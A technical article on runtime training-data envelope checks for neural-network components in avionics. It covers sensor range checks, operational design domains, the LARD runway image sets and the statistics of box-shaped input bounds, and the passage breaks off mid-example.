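# Training-Data Envelope Checks for Machine-Learning Components in Avionics

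## Range checks in avionics and the envelope check modelled on them

A training-data envelope check is a runtime test on the input of a machine-learning component in an aircraft. It accepts inputs that resemble the component's training data and rejects those that do not. When it rejects an input, conventional software or the crew takes over. The check is modelled on the much older range check, which compares a sensor value with fixed lower and upper limits. Range checks are common in avionics, the electronic systems of an aircraft, because each takes only a few instructions and an engineer can verify it completely. An envelope check is an attempt to apply a similarly simple test to components that are too complicated to inspect.

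A learned component is a function, usually a neural network, that developers fit to data and freeze before installing it in the aircraft. Its training envelope is the region of input space that the training data cover, however one draws the boundary.

### Conventional checks on an air data signal

Angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, is a good example of a signal to which conventional checks are applied. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. In its investigation of a 2008 accident, the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) described how the Airbus A330 processes this signal. A small vane on the fuselage turns with the airflow and can move between -65 and +65 degrees. A reference unit corrects the reading for a 25-degree offset, so its output can range from -40 to +90 degrees. In ordinary operation the angle stays between 1 and 10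 degrees.

A designer could set the limits of an angle-of-attack range check at -40 and +90 degrees, but the check would then catch only values that no working vane can produce, such as a corrupted data word. Limits based on flight physics are tighter and catch more. The A330's flight control computers used such limits. If the angle of attack they were about to use was outside -10 to +30 degrees, they reverted from their normal control law to an alternate law without high-angle-of-attack protection.

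Even a limit that seems to follow from physics depends on an assumption about where the aircraft flies. *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off* (2020), a paper on monitoring autonomous aircraft, gives the simple example of checking that measured altitude is not negative, and treats negative values as meaningless. But *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) describes a take-off function specified for altitudes down to -1,300 feet. If altitude there means height above sea level, the test would reject valid readings.

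Avionics use a validity flag alongside the limits. Each data word from the A330's reference units carries a status field with one of four values: normal operation, functional test, no computed data, or failure warning. In flight, only "normal operation" counts as valid, and the flight control computers ignore a parameter with any other status. The flag depends on the sending unit detecting its own fault. If the unit sends wrong data marked as valid, the receiving computer needs its own checks.

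One bad sample does not prove that a sensor has failed, so most checks require bad readings to continue for a set time, called the persistence time. The A330 computers compared the three angle-of-attack values with their median every 40 milliseconds. If one value stayed beyond a threshold for more than a second, about 25 samples in a row, they rejected that unit's air data for the rest of the flight. Meanwhile they held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. The ATSB's *Angle or attack processing algorithm* reports that two well-timed spikes defeated this arrangement in the 2008 accident and that Airbus later removed it.

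A continuous timer can also miss intermittent faults, because the count restarts each time the value drops back. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* (2016) instead treats an airspeed sensor as faulty if its error measure exceeds the threshold in at least three of the last ten samples. The designers chose the smallest threshold that rejected no healthy sensor in simulations with the strongest wind and the fastest wind change they assumed.

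Requiring a fault to persist before declaring a sensor invalid delays detection. *Airspeed Validation*, a documentation page for the open-source autopilot PX4, describes a flight in which rain blocked the pitot tube, the forward-facing probe that measures airspeed. The autopilot compared measured airspeed with a prediction from satellite ground speed and wind, and declared the sensor invalid four seconds after the blockage. Accumulating enough error took two seconds, and a fixed hold time added two more. A different test, which checks whether the measured airspeed is high enough to produce the lift the aircraft evidently has, would have triggered at once. PX4 leaves that test off by default because it often triggers during manual landings, when the aircraft slows down anyway.

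A rate check compares successive samples and rejects any change faster than the aircraft could make. The A330 used a related device, a rate limiter, which passes the signal but caps its rate of change, so that a sudden jump reaches the control law as a ramp. Designers must set both limits high enough to allow for real gusts and manoeuvres. *Robust Air Data Sensor Fault Diagnosis With Enhanced Fault Sensitivity* simulates one vane that runs away at 10 degrees per second and another at 1 degree per second. An ordinary pull-up can also produce the slower change, so a rate check alone would probably miss that fault.

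Sensors can also freeze. PX4 treats airspeed as missing after one second without new data, and as stuck when the reading has not changed for more than two seconds. The stuck-value check works because the last digits of a working sensor's reading normally fluctuate, even in calm air. A sensor with coarse resolution may repeat a value even when it is working, and PX4 lists very low resolution among the common causes of a failed stuck-value check.

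A stuck sensor is hard to detect in steady cruise because the true value hardly changes either. Some monitors therefore wait for a manoeuvre. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *How aircraft decide which sensor data to trust* explains that Boeing's software monitors on the 737 MAX check that the angle-of-attack vanes respond when the aircraft pitches up at take-off. PX4 similarly checks that the airspeed reading rises when the nose is down and the throttle is at least 5% above its trim setting. In one flight with an iced pitot tube, this check flagged the fault more than a minute before the comparison with satellite speed would have.

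Even together, these single-signal checks cannot catch every fault. *Implementation of real-time moving horizon estimation* (2016), a study of air data faults, includes oscillation, jamming, runaway and bias in its benchmark. A frozen-value check can detect jamming, and a runaway eventually exceeds a rate or range limit. But an airspeed sensor with a constant bias of 5 knots gives plausible values that change normally, and only comparison with another source reveals the error. *Enhanced fault detection and diagnosis solutions for air data systems* (Goupil, 2026), an Airbus document for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes current certified monitoring as mainly consistency tests, cross-checks, built-in tests and inspection.

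### Why a learned component needs a further test

The checks described so far test whether a number is a true measurement. A conventional function needs little more, because its designer decided what it does over the whole range of valid inputs. If it reads from a lookup table, for example, somebody had to choose what happens beyond the last entry. A neural network has no last entry, so its designer can build it without deciding how it should handle inputs outside its training data.

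The running example is an invented network with four inputs: angle of attack, pitch attitude (the angle of the nose above the horizon), flight-path angle (the angle at which the aircraft actually climbs or descends) and airspeed. In its training data the angle of attack runs from -4 to 25 degrees. In wings-level flight in still air, geometry ties three of the inputs together:

pitch attitude = flight-path angle + angle of attack

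Angle of attack equals pitch minus climb angle if pitch and angle of attack are measured from the same body axis. For example, an aircraft climbing at 2 degrees with its nose 5 degrees up has an angle of attack of 3 degrees. The training data satisfy this relation to within 1.5 degrees, a margin that allows for sensor noise and small disturbances.

In a network of the common rectified-linear form, each internal unit computes max(0, w·x + c), a weighted sum of its inputs x plus a constant, cut off at zero. The output is a weighted sum of these units, so it forms a surface of flat pieces joined at kinks. There are finitely many kinks, and beyond the last one in any direction the surface is a straight slope. At an angle of attack of 60 degrees, the network returns a number in the same format and after the same computing time as at 6 degrees. The slope that produced it depends on weights left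 by training, which included no examples above 25 degrees to correct it.

A confidence score does not solve the problem. A network that chooses between two classes typically computes a score for each, z₁ and z₂, and reports its confidence in the first as 1/(1 + e^(z₂ − z₁)). If the gap between the scores widens along one of those endless slopes, the confidence approaches 100% as the input moves further from the data. Experiments also show that high confidence is poor evidence here. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey, traces its field to the observation that deep networks are often overconfident when they classify kinds of samples that were absent from training. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which an image looks valid and the network reports high confidence, but the internal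 features it normally relies on are absent.

### An impossible value and an unfamiliar one

A failed range check means that the value is impossible or the sensor has failed, whereas a value can fail an envelope check and still be correct, because that check only tests whether the training data contain anything like it.

When an aircraft carrying the invented network is close to the stall, its healthy vanes might read 27 degrees. That reading is within the hardware limits of -40 and +90 degrees and the A330's tighter limits of -10 and +30, but it fails an envelope check at 25 degrees. Similarly, if the aircraft flies at 70 metres per second into an updraught of 5 metres per second, the rising air adds about 4 degrees to the angle of attack before pitch or flight path has time to change. All the sensors are correct, but the inputs depart from the still-air relation by more than twice the 1.5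 degrees seen in training.

Goupil describes fault-free conditions in which a sensor monitor must not report a fault, including flight near or in the stall, strong sideslip, and winds reconstructed from real events. In one of those events, a strong tailwind and a downward air stream increased the angle of attack until the aircraft's protection function activated. An envelope check, however, would be correct to reject inputs from such conditions if the training data lack those conditions and the network's output is wrong in them.

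The two checks also call for different responses. When a sensor fails a range check, the system stops using it but keeps the function, which can run on the remaining sensors. When a reading fails an envelope check, the system should discard the network's output but keep the reading, because the fallback function may need it to return the aircraft to safe flight. There is also no obvious reason to reject the network's output for the rest of the flight, as the A330 did with a failed unit, since an aircraft that has left the training envelope can re-enter it.

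A sensor monitor raises a false alarm when it reports a fault that does not exist, whereas an envelope check raises one when it rejects an input on which the learned component would have been right. Rejecting a reading of 27 degrees from a healthy vane is therefore a false alarm only if the network would have handled it correctly. An envelope check misses a detection when it accepts an input on which the component is wrong.

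### Operating domain, training distribution and model scope

The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of operating conditions in which a learned component is specified to work. Kaakai and colleagues derive the ODD from the top down, starting with the aircraft's operational domain and allocating part of it to each system and finally to the model. They describe the ODD by ranges of parameters. These may be environmental (air temperature, wind), operational (angle of attack, pitch) or related to system health, such as whether the component must cope with a failed sensor.

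An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data; otherwise it is out-of-distribution. However, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) point out in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that nobody can say for certain whether a single new data point came from the same distribution as a finite training set.

The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right. Guérin and colleagues write it as D_f = {x : f(x) = Ω(x)}, where f(x) is the model's output and Ω(x) is the true answer. For a network that outputs a continuous quantity, a tolerance, |f(x) − Ω(x)| ≤ ε, would replace the equality.

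None of the three regions has to contain another. In Kaakai and colleagues' example, the take-off function's ODD reaches down to -1,300 feet, but there were too few take-off data from below sea level. A take-off there is inside the ODD but outside the distribution, so the engineers restricted the model itself to altitudes of 0 feet and above. Training data can also lie outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found that only about 64% of the training images for a runway detector lay inside its ODD. The rest were in-distribution by definition but outside the specification.

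Guérin and colleagues illustrate the distribution and the model scope with examples from a standard set of small photographs. Their network mislabelled an unaltered test photograph, an error inside the distribution. It also correctly recognised a cat in a photograph brightened so strongly that they count it as out-of-distribution. Only 38% of the network's answers were still right at that brightness.

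The ODD can also differ from the model scope. Kaakai and colleagues describe a take-off at 14,000 feet in air warmer than that of the training data. Altitude and Mach number are both within their specified ranges, but the model's response is wrong because nobody had listed temperature as a parameter. Conversely, if the specification of the invented network stopped at 20 degrees, the network could still be right at 22.

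Dario and colleagues nevertheless choose to draw the in-distribution region and the model scope inside the ODD. Safety authorities recommend that developers collect data to represent a pre-specified ODD, and an input outside the ODD should never reach the model, even if the model would handle it well. This is a sensible aim, but the 64% figure suggests that developers should measure whether their data meet it.

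The model scope is the region that matters for safety, but no monitor can directly test in flight whether an input lies inside it, because that would require the true answer Ω(x), which the component is there to supply. An envelope check uses the training envelope as a substitute. It examines only the input, so given the same training data and limits, it accepts and rejects the same inputs for a well-trained network as for a badly trained one.

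## Choosing the quantities to check and the source of their limits

The designer of an envelope check must first decide which quantities to test and where their limits come from. Mistakes in these choices weaken the check however the boundary is drawn, because no boundary can exclude a condition that none of the tested quantities reflects.

### Network inputs, aircraft state and image properties

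For a network with a few physical inputs, the obvious quantities to check are the inputs themselves. The check on the invented network can read the same four inputs, each of which has a unit and a range that an engineer can judge.

Checking only the model's inputs may not be enough. In the warm-air take-off described by Kaakai and colleagues, a check on air temperature could have rejected the input even if the model does not use temperature. A designer should therefore look for conditions that affect the right answer but hardly varied in the training data. For the invented network, these might include the flap setting or ice on the wing.

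Where the check reads its values in the processing also matters. A learned component usually contains software that scales and converts inputs before they reach the network. Kaakai and colleagues give the example of an altitude of 20,000 feet, well outside the take-off envelope, that a scaling error turns into 2,000 feet. A check before scaling would reject the original value, but a check after scaling would accept the converted one. If scaling instead turns a good value into an impossible one, only a check after scaling can catch the error. Comparing a number with two limits takes so little computation that it can be done in both places.

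A camera image is a much harder case. *LARD* (Landing Approach Runway Detection; Ducoffe, Carrere and colleagues, 2023) presents a set of mostly synthetic images for training networks to find a runway in the view from the nose of a landing aircraft. Each training image has 2,448 by 2,648 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes about 19 million input values.

Lower and upper limits taken from the training images separately for each pixel value would be useless. Over thousands of images, most pixels will have shown dark ground in some and bright sky or paint in others, so their limits will be close to the full range and reject almost nothing. Even random noise could pass. Where a pixel's limits are narrower, good new images will exceed them by chance. If each of the 19 million values had a one-in-a-million chance of falling outside its limits, an ordinary image would have about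 19 violations on average.

Dario and colleagues instead compute four properties of the whole image: brightness, saturation, entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges. These are easy to bound and respond to fog, glare or a noisy sensor, but they discard most of the arrangement of the image. Shuffling the pixels at random, for example, would not change the average brightness or saturation. A more realistic problem is a motorway, which from far away has a runway's shape and clear borders, while the markings that distinguish the two are probably invisible, as Cappi, Cohen and colleagues (2024) note in *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?*. Its brightness and amount of edges would presumably be within the normal range too.

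Dario and colleagues also test the state of the aircraft, assuming that a satellite receiver provides its position and inertial sensors provide its attitude. They use the distance to the runway, the vertical and lateral angles of the approach path, and the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify fixed rules on these six quantities, but the rules do not involve the image. When the team added blur, fog and noise to its test images, the aircraft's position and attitude stayed the same, so no check on those quantities could have rejected the images.

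The check also needs to know beforehand where the aircraft is relative to the runway, which is what the vision system exists to work out. A rough position is enough in the middle of an approach cone several kilometres long, but near the edge a small error can change the result. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, met the same problem when they rendered one approach with several map sources. The runway's location differed slightly between sources, so a position just inside the cone in one could be outside it in another. The team added tolerance margins to allow for this.

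Cappi and colleagues try to connect the two levels by translating flight conditions into properties of the image. For example, they translate a range of weather into a range of contrast and brightness, and use the geometry of the approach to determine where in the image the runway can appear. These properties help a developer judge whether a data set is complete, but only some of them can be used in an envelope check. The check can measure contrast before the network runs. The runway's position has to be found by the network itself, so checking it would mean checking the network's output.

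### Limits from the specification, the data or both

For each quantity, the ODD gives one pair of limits and the training data give another. Suppose the ODD of the invented network covers angles of attack from -6 to 20 degrees, while its training data run from -4 to 25. Limits from the ODD alone would admit angles between -6 and -4 degrees, for which the network has no examples. Limits from the data alone would admit angles between 20 and 25 degrees, where nobody has required the network to work and where the safety assessment may not apply. The intersection excludes both:

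lower limit = max(-6, -4) = -4 degrees

upper limit = min(20, 25) = 20 degrees

The intersection is the sensible default, but the check should record which limit caused each rejection. At 22 degrees the aircraft is outside the specified conditions, so the input should be rejected. At -5 degrees the component ought to work, but the developers lack the data to support it. If that happens often in service, they must collect more data or narrow the specification. Such gaps in the data can be large. For example, recorded collision-avoidance states leave much of the known domain uncovered. Dario and colleagues separate the two causes by testing the specified limits first and then the limits from the data.

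Kaakai and colleagues deal with the gap by giving the model a smaller ODD than the machine-learning constituent, which consists of the model and its pre-processing and post-processing. The constituent must receive and process every input in its ODD, but it must keep inputs outside the model's ODD from reaching the model, for example by switching to a fallback function. The envelope check and the switch can therefore be part of the constituent. The rest of the aircraft can rely on the constituent over its whole ODD if the fallback function covers the part that the model does not.

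### EASA's guidance on the ODD

EASA's guidance also starts from the specification. As Cappi and colleagues quote it, Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper on AI (EASA, March 2024) attaches the ODD to the constituent rather than to the whole system. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) describes this ODD, the system's concept of operations and the system's operational domain as equally central to "learning assurance", EASA's counterpart to development assurance for conventional software. Dario and colleagues also cite Issue 2 for the need to monitor out-of-distribution inputs during operation.

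A joint working group of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been drafting a more detailed industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983. According to Cappi and colleagues, the draft calls for developers to trace the ODD to the data sets to find parts of the ODD that have no data, and to trace the data sets back to the ODD to find data that do not belong. When Kaakai and colleagues wrote in 2023, aviation standards had no process for verifying such coverage.

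EASA (2026) has since released Proposed Issue 03, with comments due by 12 August 2026. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", in which the human user may be remote or absent. EASA (2026) still listed it as a proposal in a paper for a conference on 7 to 11 September, and there was no sign of a final Issue 03 by early October. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards domain-specific requirements.

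### Categories of data point

Kaakai and colleagues sort data points by their relation to an ODD, which helps in deciding what a boundary should do. Their take-off constituent has an ODD of Mach 0 to 0.4 and -1,300 to 15,000 feet. The model inside it covers the same speeds, but its altitude range starts at 0 feet. The last column of the table applies their categories to an envelope check on Mach number and altitude.

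| Category | Meaning | Example | Consequence for the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, with correct data | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 ft | Should accept |
| Edge case | Exactly one parameter at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 ft, for the model | Should accept, so the limit itself must count as inside |
| Feasible corner case | Parameters at their limits in a combination the component must handle | Mach 0.4 at -1,300 ft, for the constituent | Should accept, so the component must work there |
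| Infeasible corner case | Parameters at their limits in a combination outside the intended function | Mach 0 at 15,000 ft, where no runway exists | Should reject, but separate limits accept it |
| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 ft | Should reject |
| Inlier | Inside the ODD only because of a data error | The same outlier with its altitude scaled to 2,000 ft | Should reject, but accepts |
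| Novelty | Inside the ODD only because the ODD lacks a parameter | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 ft in unusually warm air | Should reject, but accepts |

As written, the definition of a corner case requires only one parameter to be at its limit, so it would include every edge case. All the examples have two parameters at their limits, which is evidently what the definition was meant to require.

A point's category depends on whether one uses the constituent's ODD or the model's. Mach 0.4 at -1,300 feet is a feasible corner case for the constituent and an outlier for the model, so the constituent should accept it and then withhold it from the model. No aircraft takes off from a runway at 15,000 feet, but a failed airspeed sensor could still produce the infeasible corner's combination of speed and altitude in flight, and separate limits on each would let it through.

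Inliers and novelties are the difficult categories, because limits on the same two quantities that are tight enough to exclude them would also exclude the nominal points around them. Kaakai and colleagues suggest cross-checking with a dissimilar source to guard against inliers. For novelties, they rely mainly on a thorough search for missing parameters during development, arguing that if a monitor could detect a novelty, the developers would already have included the relevant feature in the ODD. A range check on the model's output may catch some of the remaining cases if the wrong response is extreme enough.

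Outliers can also reveal a mistake in the specification. For example, heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off. If the developers overlooked these aircraft when they set the limit at Mach 0.4, a correctly working check will reject normal flights. Kaakai and colleagues recommend that developers analyse outliers found in service and revise the ODD where necessary. Raising the limit to Mach 0.5 would be safe only after the developers had trained and tested the model at speeds between Mach 0.4 and 0.5.

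### The LARD images outside the landing cone

The LARD images illustrate how far data and specification can diverge, even when the same people produce both. Ducoffe and colleagues defined a "generic landing approach cone" by limits on the six quantities of position and attitude. They generated approaches by adding Gaussian noise to the centre of each range. Cappi and colleagues, several of whom had worked on LARD, used the cone as the system's ODD and checked coverage by plotting aircraft positions. The training images spanned the whole cone.

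Dario and colleagues got their figure of 64% by comparing each image with the limits and finding that 7,868 of 12,212 lay inside. The other 4,344 exceeded at least one limit. The full training set has 14,433 images, but Dario and colleagues apparently left out those of five runways that LARD reserves for comparing synthetic and real images.

Both findings can be true. A plot of positions shows gaps in the cone, but it involves only three of the six quantities, so an image taken in a steep bank can still appear inside. Gaussian noise also has no fixed limits, and even if few images exceed the limits of any one quantity, many more can exceed the limits of at least one of the six. If the six varied independently and each exceeded its limits in about 7% of images, about 65% of the images would be inside all six, since 0.93⁶ ≈ 0.65. The way rotations are applied may also contribute. Bougacha and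 colleagues found that when a generator applies roll, pitch and yaw one after another, each rotation can alter the others, so the final attitude may differ from the intended one.

The specification changed as well. Bougacha and colleagues redefined the cone for LARD 2.0:

| Quantity | Original LARD cone | LARD 2.0 cone |
|---|---|---|
| Distance along the track | 0.08 to 3 nautical miles from the aiming point | 280 to 6,000 m from the threshold |
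| Vertical path angle | -3.8 to -2.2° | -5.2 to -1.8° |
| Lateral path angle | -4 to 4° | -3 to 3° |
| Pitch | -8 to 0° | -15 to 5° |
| Roll | -10 to 10° | ±30° far out, narrowing to ±10° |
| Yaw | -10 to 10° | ±24° far out, narrowing to ±18.5° |

An image taken five kilometres out in a 20-degree bank is outside the original cone but can be inside the new one. The check therefore needs to record which version of the specification its limits came from. Because the new roll and yaw limits also depend on distance, a check must find the right segment of the approach before applying that segment's limits.

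Dario and colleagues removed the out-of-domain images before training. This made their data match the ODD, but it removed more than a third of the images and left the network with no examples from beyond the limits. Even so, when they later tested a check on the cone, the check rejected more images that the detector handled correctly than images that the detector got wrong.

If developers keep the out-of-domain images, the network learns from both sides of each limit. But limits computed from all the images would let the check accept approaches outside the operational design domain (ODD), so the developers must restrict the envelope to the ODD.

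LARD 2.0 offers some evidence for keeping them. Bougacha and colleagues trained one detector to find only runways whose cone contained the aircraft, and another to find runways slightly outside that condition as well. Of 8,178 such near-boundary runways in the test set, the first detector found 4,632 and the second 7,808. Inside the ODD, the second detector had a lower mean average precision (a score from 0 to 1 that penalises missed runways and false detections), 0.627 against 0.697, because the calculation counted every near-boundary runway it found as a false detection. With a score that allowed those detections, the second detector reached 0.698 and the first 0.688. The comparison is indirect, because the detectors differed in which runways counted as targets, and neither had whole images removed from its training set.

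This partly conflicts with Kaakai and colleagues, who want developers to exclude outliers from training, but they also allow the model's ODD to be wider than the operational domain to make the model more robust. A developer could specify a margin around the cone as part of the model's ODD, train on images from that margin, and set the check at the cone itself. That seems better than discarding the images or letting them widen the check without a deliberate decision.

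### Preparing the data

Limits computed from data depend on the accuracy of the most extreme records. If one corrupted record in the invented network's data gave an angle of attack of 90 degrees, the upper limit would jump from 25 to 90, and no working vane could exceed it. Before computing the limits, developers should therefore apply the conventional checks to the recordings and drop records with a bad validity flag, a frozen signal or a value the aircraft could not have reached.

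A record should not be deleted just because it is rare. A reading of 25 degrees from a healthy vane near the stall may be the rarest value in the set and also one of the most useful. Deleting it would make the check reject a condition the network was trained on. A deletion needs a cause, such as disagreement with the other vanes. The same record must also be removed from the network's training data, so that the envelope describes the data the network learned from.

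Cleaning the data can also narrow its coverage. LARD 2.0 calls for 30 images of each of about 980 runways, or roughly 30,000 per image source. After quality control, about 18,000 remained for Bing Maps and 26,000 for Microsoft's Flight Simulator, with the other sources in between. Bougacha and colleagues discarded, for example, images with badly degraded runway markings and images with a camera position inside a hillside. Airports in mountains probably lost more images than airports on plains. Limits computed before cleaning could therefore include conditions missing from the final data.

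Exact duplicates do not change a minimum or maximum, but they can change a limit based on frequency. Suppose a data set contains 100 flights of equal length, one of them at dusk, and a brightness limit excludes the darkest 1% of images, which are those from the dusk flight. If a merging error stores that flight ten times, it makes up about 9% of the images, and the same rule admits most of its images, although the data still contain only one dusk flight.

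Near copies are harder to find. A recorder that takes ten samples a second produces 36,000 records in an hour, all from one aircraft in one day's weather. LARD has about 450 training images per runway, and Ducoffe and colleagues decided against having thousands per runway because the images would be too similar. For anything that depends on how the runway or its surroundings look, the effective sample size is closer to the number of runways than to the number of images.

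The similarity between records from the same flight matters most when developers estimate the check's false-alarm rate. If they hold back a random tenth of the records for testing, almost every held-back record will have a close neighbour from the same flight in the training data, and the check will accept nearly all of them. The estimated rate will then be too low for a new flight. Dario and colleagues avoided a similar leak by assigning whole runways to either training or validation, and Bougacha and colleagues separated whole airports. For recorded flight data, the natural unit to split by is at least the flight, and perhaps the aircraft or the season.

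Finally, the data, the specification and the check must use the same units and reference points. The original LARD cone measures distance from the aiming point, 300 metres beyond the runway threshold, while LARD 2.0 measures it from the threshold. The original definition also lists the vertical path angle as [-2.2, -3.8], with the larger number first. A program that copied these as the lower and upper limits would reject every image, and someone would soon notice. A mistake that makes the check accept every value can go unnoticed. If the invented network's limits are -4 and 25 degrees but the check receives the angle in radians, the vane's whole range of -40 to +90 degrees becomes -0.70 to 1.57, and the check will never reject anything.

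## Setting a lower and upper bound for each input

The simplest training envelope is a box. For each checked quantity, or feature, the developers record the lowest and highest values in the training data, and the check rejects an input if any feature is outside its two limits. For d features, the aircraft stores 2d numbers and makes at most 2d comparisons.

### Building the box

Starting from the cleaned training records, the developers take each feature i in turn, find its lowest and highest values, and widen the interval by a margin δᵢ:

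mᵢ = min(xᵢ) − δᵢ

Mᵢ = max(xᵢ) + δᵢ

Where the ODD sets a tighter limit than the data, the check uses the ODD limit. In flight, it accepts an input x only if mᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ Mᵢ for every feature i.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) gives the same formulas for values computed inside a network, and *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) also explores this use of boxes. The 2023 formulas use one margin for every value, but physical inputs each need their own because half a degree and half a metre per second are not comparable. The 2023 paper also describes a monitor that tolerates a fixed number of violations. That may suit a layer with hundreds of internal values, but a check on four physical inputs that tolerated one violation would accept an angle of attack of 60 degrees whenever the other three inputs were normal.

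Each margin needs a reason. Suppose the developers of the invented network recorded its training data with an accurate test probe, but the vanes in service can be wrong by half a degree. A healthy vane can then read 25.5 degrees when the true angle is 25, and a margin of 0.5 degrees prevents a false alarm. Widening every interval by 10% would add 2.9 degrees to the upper limit of this 29-degree range, raising it to 27.9 degrees, further into the region near the stall. This would be easier to program, but the larger margin would have no connection to the vane or the network. Any margin also admits values that are not in the training data, so the developers must test the network on those values.

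### Minimum and maximum, or quantiles

Limits set at the minimum and maximum depend on only two records per feature, so one bad record can widen them, as the corrupted reading of 90 degrees did. Quantile limits are less sensitive to such errors. With 10,000 records, the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles lie at about the 50th lowest and 50th highest values. A single corrupted high reading moves the upper limit by only one rank, and about 50 such readings would be needed to push it beyond the valid data.

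However, quantile limits reject valid data by design. Each feature's limits exclude about 1% of the records. With five features, the total is about 1% if the same records are extreme in every feature and about 5% if no record is extreme in more than one. In the invented network's data, the excluded records would include the rare but useful readings near the stall.

A network has little to learn from where data is sparse at the extremes, which is an argument for quantile limits. However, a quantile fixes only the share of records beyond the limit, while learning depends on their number and variety. One per cent of ten million records is 100,000, which may be enough. A better rule might be to take each flight's highest value and set the upper limit at the third highest of these, so that three separate flights have reached it. Where the developers have cleaned the data well, the minimum and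 maximum seem the better default, because every rejection then simply means that no training record went that far.

### How often a box rejects ordinary inputs

Even an input from the same distribution as the training data can fall outside the box, because a finite sample rarely contains the most extreme value that can occur. For one feature without a margin, the expected rate is easy to derive. Suppose that the n training values and the next value in flight are independent samples from one continuous distribution, and arrange all n + 1 in order. Nothing distinguishes the new value from the others, so it is equally likely to occupy any of the n + 1 places. It lies outside the recorded range only if it comes first or last:

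P(outside) = 2/(n + 1)

The distribution can have any shape. For d features, the chance that at least one is outside cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances:

P(rejection) ≤ 2d/(n + 1)

This bound holds even when the features depend on one another, since dependence can only make the violations overlap. With n = 10,000 and d = 5, the bound is 10/10,001, or about 0.1%.

Quantargo's *Sample Size for Nonparametric Tolerance Interval for Continuous Distribution*, a page of software documentation, gives the corresponding formula for quantile limits. If the limits are the u-th lowest and w-th highest values, the expected share outside them is (u + w)/(n + 1). With u = w = 50 and the same 10,000 records, the expected share is 1% per feature, 50 times the rate for minimum and maximum limits.

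Even at a rejection rate of 0.1%, a check that ran every 40 milliseconds on independent inputs would reject one about every 40 seconds. A short persistence time would suppress isolated rejections.

These rates are averages over all the training sets that the developers might have collected. A set that happens to contain few extremes will produce a box that rejects more inputs. *Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) uses a result that describes this variation. The n training values divide the line into n + 1 blocks, and if the limits exclude m of these blocks, the share of the distribution inside the limits follows a beta distribution with parameters n − m + 1 and m. For one feature with limits at the minimum and maximum, m is 2.

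The same result covers boxes built by setting aside the records with the lowest and highest values of the first feature, then those with the lowest and highest values of the second among the records that remain, and so on. With five features, this excludes ten blocks. For 10,000 independent records, the formula then gives 95% confidence that the box will reject at most 0.16% of new inputs. The ordinary minimum-maximum box contains this box, so it rejects no more. *Distribution-free hyperrectangular tolerance regions for setting multivariate reference regions in laboratory medicine* (Liu, Bretz and Cortina-Borja, 2024) uses boxes with the same theoretical basis to interpret patients' test results. The proof requires only that the measurements have a continuous distribution.

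The wait for the first rejection varies even more. According to a paper on the *recurrence of extreme observations*, the chance that at least one new sample falls outside the range of n recorded samples reaches 5% after about n/38 new samples and 95% after about 3.47n. For one feature and 10,000 training records, these points are at about 260 and 35,000 samples. A trial of a few hundred inputs without a rejection is therefore weak evidence that the limits are wide enough.

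### Why flight records are not independent samples

The derivation assumed that every record was drawn independently, but successive records from one flight are nearly identical. The 0.1% figure is therefore too high for the record that follows the last training record, which will probably be inside the box. It is far too low for a flight on another day, with a heavier aircraft in rougher air, which may be outside the box for minutes at a time.

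A sounder calculation uses the flight as the unit. Suppose the training data come from 100 independent flights that are representative of future ones. By the same ordering argument, the next flight's highest angle of attack has a 1/101 chance of exceeding the maximum from every earlier flight, and its lowest has the same chance of falling below every earlier minimum. For five features with two limits each, the chance of at least one violation during the flight is at most 10/101, or about 10%.

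So the same data set might suggest one rejection in 1,000 records or a rejection in up to one flight in ten. An airline would notice the second figure. That figure also assumes that the flights are representative, and 100 summer flights by one aircraft do not represent a fleet in winter. Data from 1,000 representative flights would reduce the bound to about 1%, but more records from the original 100 flights would not reduce it.

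### Combinations that the data do not contain

The rejection rate measures how often a box rejects ordinary inputs. Enlarging the box never raises this rate, but it can add space where there are no training data.

Suppose that the training data, after suitable scaling, fill a ball. The smallest box around a ball of radius r has sides of length 2r. In d dimensions, the ball fills this share of the box:

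π^(d/2) / (2^d × Γ(d/2 + 1))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions.

| Number of features | Share of the box that the ball fills |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78.5% |
| 5 | 16.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% |

The rest of the volume is in the corners, where several features are near their limits at once. With d features, a corner is √d times as far from the centre as the middle of a face, which is more than three times as far when there are ten features. The number of corners also doubles with each added feature. These percentages are shares of volume, and ordinary inputs rarely fall in the corners. However, a sensor fault or an unusual manoeuvre can produce an input there, and the box would accept it.

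When the features are physically related, the data fill even less of the box. Suppose that in the invented network's training data, pitch runs from -10 to 30 degrees and flight-path angle from -12 to 15. For any given angle of attack and flight-path angle, only a 3-degree band of pitch agrees with the still-air relation to within 1.5 degrees. That band is at most 7.5% of the 40-degree pitch range, so the training data contain no examples from at least 92.5% of the box in these three inputs.

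For instance, the aircraft may be flying level with its nose 3 degrees up when a faulty vane reads 18 degrees:

| Input | Value | Limits from the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Angle of attack | 18° | -4 to 25° |
| Pitch attitude | 3° | -10 to 30° |
| Flight-path angle | 0° | -12 to 15° |

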